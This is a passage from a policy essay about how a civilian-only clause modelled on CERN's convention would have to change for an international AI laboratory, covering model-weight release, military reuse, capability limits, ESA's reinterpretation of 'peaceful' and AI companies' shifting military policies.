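The German cases also do not show that governments would refuse a civilian rule for a shared laboratory. A government can fund military AI at home and still agree to keep a joint project civilian, as CERN's member states do with physics. But it would find that harder to justify if the joint project took a large share of its AI money and best researchers. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its proposed laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years.

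### Whether inspections should come first

Some advocates of an AI treaty think a CERN for AI is a distraction. In their view, AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement and political will than from a lack of research, and a new public laboratory would spend years catching up with the companies and do little to restrain them. They think merging the leading companies into one cautious project would help but is unrealistic. They would rather have governments agree on limits to AI and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

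Chatham House accepts that the IAEA may be a better model than CERN, and that a laboratory could prove too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary. But it argues that a laboratory could complement treaties, standards bodies and national laws. A laboratory does research, while an inspectorate checks whether others are keeping to an agreement, so neither replaces the other.

The laboratory might also develop tools for inspectors. Brundage suggests that its technology could help detect secret chip production and breaches of arms-control agreements. The Centre for Future Generations includes among the laboratory's possible projects tamper-resistant hardware, which could help verify how people use AI chips. This is a good reason to build both the laboratory and an inspection system eventually, but governments have limited time and money for AI diplomacy, so the complaint about priorities remains.

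A treaty matters more for military AI than a civilian-only rule like CERN's, which would not limit the members' own military programmes. Only an agreement between states could limit those, and it would be difficult to achieve. The IAEA's inspections, for example, do not cover the weapons programmes of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes.

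## How the clause would have to change for AI

An AI laboratory that refused all military work could still help armies anywhere by publishing a capable model. CERN's founders avoided this problem by choosing a subject remote from weapons, but a laboratory that builds general-purpose AI cannot do the same.

Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they use it for or switch it off. They can also remove the developer's safeguards and train the model further on their own data, which usually costs far less than building one from scratch.

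An AI laboratory could not recall model weights once it had released them, just as CERN cannot recall a published physics paper. But turning a paper into a device takes skilled people and equipment, whereas a model works as soon as someone loads the weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) groups trained models with data and algorithms as easy to share and hard to control. Computer chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies can make them.

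A licence that prohibits military use does little once a model's weights are public. Meta attached such a ban to Llama, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had used Llama to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Meta called the use unauthorized but could not stop it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists ChatBIT among military systems that developers have demonstrated, along with Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI built for command and targeting.

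In AI, then, the two halves of the sentence in Article II can conflict. The military-work clause keeps the laboratory from working for an army, but the publication duty may oblige it to publish a finished tool that the army could use. Whether it does depends on what "results" means. At CERN, results are mostly measurements and theories. In AI, they could mean the scientific findings, the code or the weights, so a new treaty would have to specify which of these it covers.

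Article II also allows results to be "otherwise made generally available". A laboratory could argue that it meets this duty by letting anyone send questions to a model kept on the laboratory's own computers. That argument is weak if the purpose is to let other scientists check the work, since many experiments on a model require its weights.

### Mathematics that affects security

Restricting the laboratory to pure science would not remove the conflict. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Cryptographers measure the difficulty with public challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number (Cook, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the help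 of the company's model Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that both men used AI coding agents to adapt open-source software to graphics processors. Weis's run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 processors running continuously, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA, an older standard. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

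Nobody did this work for a military requirement, so Article II would permit it and then require its publication. An intelligence agency with a store of old encrypted messages could still use it. The primes of a challenge number are harmless in themselves, but an attacker would want the adapted software. Yet banks and governments would learn from publication that they need to replace their old keys, and they may be slow to do so without proof.

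Delaying publication can serve both aims if the laboratory uses the time to warn the people at risk. Cryptographers have apparently begun to organize for this. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring site, describes a panel of 21 cryptographers, called CIRG, that assesses reported breaks and handles their disclosure.

### A hypothetical flood-mapping model

A treaty could limit the laboratory by purpose, by user or by capability. To compare these limits, suppose the laboratory trains a model to map flood damage from satellite images. Relief agencies want to know which roads are passable, so the model learns to recognize vehicles. With some further training, it could distinguish tanks from lorries.

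A limit by purpose is closest to CERN's rule, and would ban projects that the laboratory undertakes to meet a military need. An auditor would look for breaches in funding agreements, project proposals and the list of partners. Computing records could also help, because there is no obvious reason to train a flood model on thousands of labelled pictures of tanks. But the flood model passes this test even if its military use is obvious. The limit also depends on honest descriptions, because a defence ministry could get a model it wanted for military use by funding it as "disaster response".

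A limit based on who the user is would ban armed forces, intelligence agencies and perhaps arms makers from using the model. The laboratory would check each customer's identity and ownership and log their requests. Daily requests for images of the same airfield in dry weather would stand out from normal requests, such as those for images of a river basin after a storm.

Anthropic already restricts access to a model partly according to who the user is. In November 2026, it released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Neither version excludes armed forces as such, but a civilian laboratory could use the same method to give vetted relief agencies the full flood model and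 everyone else a version that hides vehicles. This works only if the laboratory does not release the model's weights.

A ban on military use can also fail through intermediaries. SpaceX's terms for its Starlink satellite service do not allow offensive military use, according to its founder, Elon Musk. *What does "exclusively peaceful" really mean?*, by Parsonson, reports that Ukrainian forces have still used Starlink for drone operations, and that Russian units reportedly obtained terminals through third parties despite the company's efforts to stop them. Access to an AI model is even easier to pass on than a terminal.

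A limit on users can also exclude people the laboratory would want to help. Soldiers often do flood relief, and the European Space Agency's *Agenda 2011* (2007) points out that disaster missions combine civilian and military transport, medical care and food supply. A strict ban on military users would deny flood maps to an army engineer rescuing stranded families.

Under a capability limit, the laboratory would test what its models can do and restrict any that pass a danger threshold, whatever their purpose. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend something similar for weapons, with extra oversight of any military system that needs machine learning to function, carries risks specific to machine learning, and helps decide on the use of lethal force. Their criteria depend on how systems behave, because labels such as "fully autonomous" miss many systems already in use.

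Their criteria would not catch the flood model until someone connected it to a weapon, but a laboratory has to decide before it releases the weights. It would need to test the model both as built and after further training on military images, since an army would do that training. Outside testers could repeat the tests, and computing records could reveal a large undeclared model. Sastry and colleagues warn that such records are less useful for small, specialized military models, which need little computing power. The adapted flood model would probably be one of these.

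The threshold is hard to set. A threshold that covers any model able to find vehicles would prevent the laboratory from building a good flood map, but if it covers only models that find tanks reliably, a model that scores just below it may pass after an incomplete test. The laboratory should also consider what armies can already do. Withholding the weights achieves little if a defence ministry can buy a better vehicle detector, and it deprives relief agencies of a free tool.

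| Limit | If the laboratory publishes the weights | If it gives access by contract |
|---|---|---|
| By purpose | An army can adapt the model, and the laboratory has broken no rule | The laboratory may supply the model to an army unless the contract adds a ban |
| By user | The ban has no practical effect, since anyone can copy the model | Relief agencies get access and armies do not, apart from resale and stolen accounts |
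| By capability | The laboratory may publish only if the model stays below the threshold after further training | The laboratory can block vehicle detection for most customers and watch for misuse |

Publishing the flood model's weights would save an army part of the work of building a targeting system, but the army would still have to adapt and test the model in its own terrain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how a model trained in forests can misidentify vehicles in a desert.

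No single limit is enough, so the most workable clause would combine several. It would keep CERN's ban on military purposes for the laboratory's own projects and require the laboratory to publish its scientific findings. The laboratory could publish a model's weights only if the model passed a capability test. Otherwise, it would keep the weights and give approved civilian users access to the model by contract. This is less open than Article II, and somebody would have to run the tests and decide who counts as civilian.

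Having no such rule is also risky. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that civilian AI advances are unusually easy to convert to military use, which tempts governments to restrict publications and researchers' travel. A laboratory with a credible test of its own might persuade its members to leave the rest of its work open.

### Three hard cases

Safety researchers sometimes have to study the abilities that a civilian laboratory wants to avoid. To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they must try to get that help from it. Their purpose is civilian, but if they get it, they have produced instructions, and sometimes also a version of the model that gives such instructions more readily.

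A broad reading of "no concern with" military work could ban such a test. That would be a mistake, because without it the laboratory could not apply a capability limit to its own models. The clause could allow researchers to measure a dangerous ability but not to improve it further than the measurement requires. They would publish the conclusion and an outline of the method, and keep the instructions secret. Measuring is hard to separate from improving, because a tester who tries harder to draw out an ability often produces a more dangerous model.

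A laboratory that defends civilian networks may need to delay publishing some results, because a flaw its model finds in hospital software could be used to attack the hospital until the software's maker fixes it. The laboratory could tell the maker first and publish after the repair. CERN already accepts short delays to secure patents, so a delay to protect patients should be compatible with the duty to publish. Armed forces use much of the same commercial software, so they would benefit from the repair too. A limit by purpose can allow this, but a limit by user that banned every benefit to an army would make civilian cybersecurity impossible.

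Security help from intelligence agencies is harder to reconcile with a civilian rule. If the US National Security Agency tested the laboratory's defences, as Brundage suggests, it could withhold any weakness it found and use it later to break in. Warnings about an impending attack are easier to accept, because the laboratory would receive information without giving any to the agency.

If the laboratory wanted its defences tested, it could give the testers a copy of its systems without the real weights and require them to report every flaw to all members, but it could not check that they had reported everything. A civilian agency might be a better choice of tester, where one exists. Germany has the Federal Office for Information Security, which belongs to the interior ministry, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence service. Civilian testers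 may know less about the most capable attackers, so the laboratory would be giving up some security to gain trust among its members.

### How the European Space Agency reread "peaceful"

The European Space Agency (ESA) shows how far a treaty's limits can shift without a change in wording. Article II of its 1975 Convention commits ESA to cooperation in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". *Space and security policy in Europe*, a 2003 publication of the EU's security institute (EUISS), said this phrase had traditionally held the agency back from openly security-related work. It had not kept ESA out of such work altogether. Europe's Ariane rockets launched the Helios-1 military reconnaissance satellites, and ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands hosted tests of Helios-1.

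The same researchers reported that ESA had recently re-examined the legal meaning of the phrase and concluded that the Convention did not restrict defence programmes. *ESA Strategic Perspectives on Space Security* (Mazurelle, 2021), a set of slides by one of the agency's security strategists, gives the reasoning. In 2003 ESA interpreted "peaceful" as "non-aggressive", based on United Nations treaties. Mazurelle wrote that, under this interpretation, ESA is not a "civil-only" agency.

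Practice changed more slowly than the legal reading. In *Agenda 2011*, ESA's directors wanted to use what civil security and defence had in common, but assumed third parties would pay the full cost of security applications. In 2013 Jean-Jacques Dordain, then director-general, told the British Parliament that ESA could do defence work without changing its Convention, SpaceNews reported. His successor, Johann-Dietrich Wörner, said he would normally call defence peaceful himself. But he told a conference in Helsinki that the member states had a "rather radical interpretation" of "peaceful purposes", and so "we are not working on any military project at all". The Jersey Evening Post reported his remarks.

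Wörner's account is hard to reconcile with ESA's 2026 reply to Parsonson, which said that the agency and its members had "consistently" read the Convention's phrase as prohibiting only aggressive activities. ESA's lawyers may well have held that view since 2003. But if Wörner was right, it was the members' political restraint that kept ESA out of military projects, and they could abandon it at any time.

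They did so in 2025. In October Josef Aschbacher, the current director-general, cited Russian drones in EU airspace and wavering American support as reasons for a new programme, European Resilience from Space. It would provide intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance, navigation and secure communications. "No new legal or international agreements are required," Aschbacher said in *ESA Director General address, Brussels 28 October*. He told a reporter that the members had discussed the wording at length the year before, according to *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*.

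Ministers approved the programme in Bremen that November, as part of a record €22.3 billion in contributions. ESA (2025) called the mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" a historic change, which is also hard to reconcile with its later claim of consistency. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025) put the initiative at €1.35 billion, while Payload's *Q&A With Laurent Jaffart, ESA's Director of Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity* reported just over €1.2 billion for defensive projects.

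ESA has since announced a directorate to serve its members' security and defence priorities, and maintained that this complied with the Convention (*Laurent Jaffart appointed Director of Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity*, 2026). In September, it gave the companies ICEYE and Leonardo contracts to design an EU observation system for security and defence users (ESA, 2026). The network Aschbacher proposed, whose satellites would together pass over the same place at least every half hour, would be excellent for both mapping floods and tracking tanks.

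The change also affected where members put their money. Parsonson reports that they pledged €167 million for one Earth-observation part of the new programme, more than the €100 million requested. Human and robotic exploration, which has few military uses, got just over €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion ESA had sought. The exploration budget might have fallen short anyway, but members choose how much to give each of these programmes, and defence now competes with exploration for the same funds.

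CERN's wording would be harder to reinterpret than ESA's "peaceful", because a defensive reconnaissance satellite is arguably peaceful but still meets a military requirement. An AI treaty that used ESA's word would let the laboratory build cyber defences for armies, and perhaps systems that choose targets for air defence. CERN's text can be amended only by unanimous agreement, but that rule would not have prevented ESA's change, which reinterpreted the text without amending it. An AI treaty would therefore need to define "military" and require unanimity for new interpretations as well as amendments.

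### How AI companies changed their own limits

AI companies have revised their limits faster than ESA did, since a company can change its policy without the agreement of treaty partners. Google adopted a limit by purpose in its 2018 AI Principles, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but removed those promises in February 2025.

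OpenAI's usage policy once prohibited "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024 the company dropped those words and kept a narrower ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. The policy then prohibited particular acts rather than the whole military field, which allowed OpenAI to take on defence customers. In 2025 it won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

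Anthropic accepted defence customers but tried to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from its contracts. In February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses and responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other military contractors. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI meanwhile reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar restrictions.

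None of these limits amounts to a civil clause, because all three companies now accept some military work. The dispute with Anthropic shows that a supplier can refuse particular uses while it controls access, but also that a powerful customer can penalize it for refusing. An international laboratory might face the same pressure from its own council, where the governments that wanted military access would also fund the laboratory.
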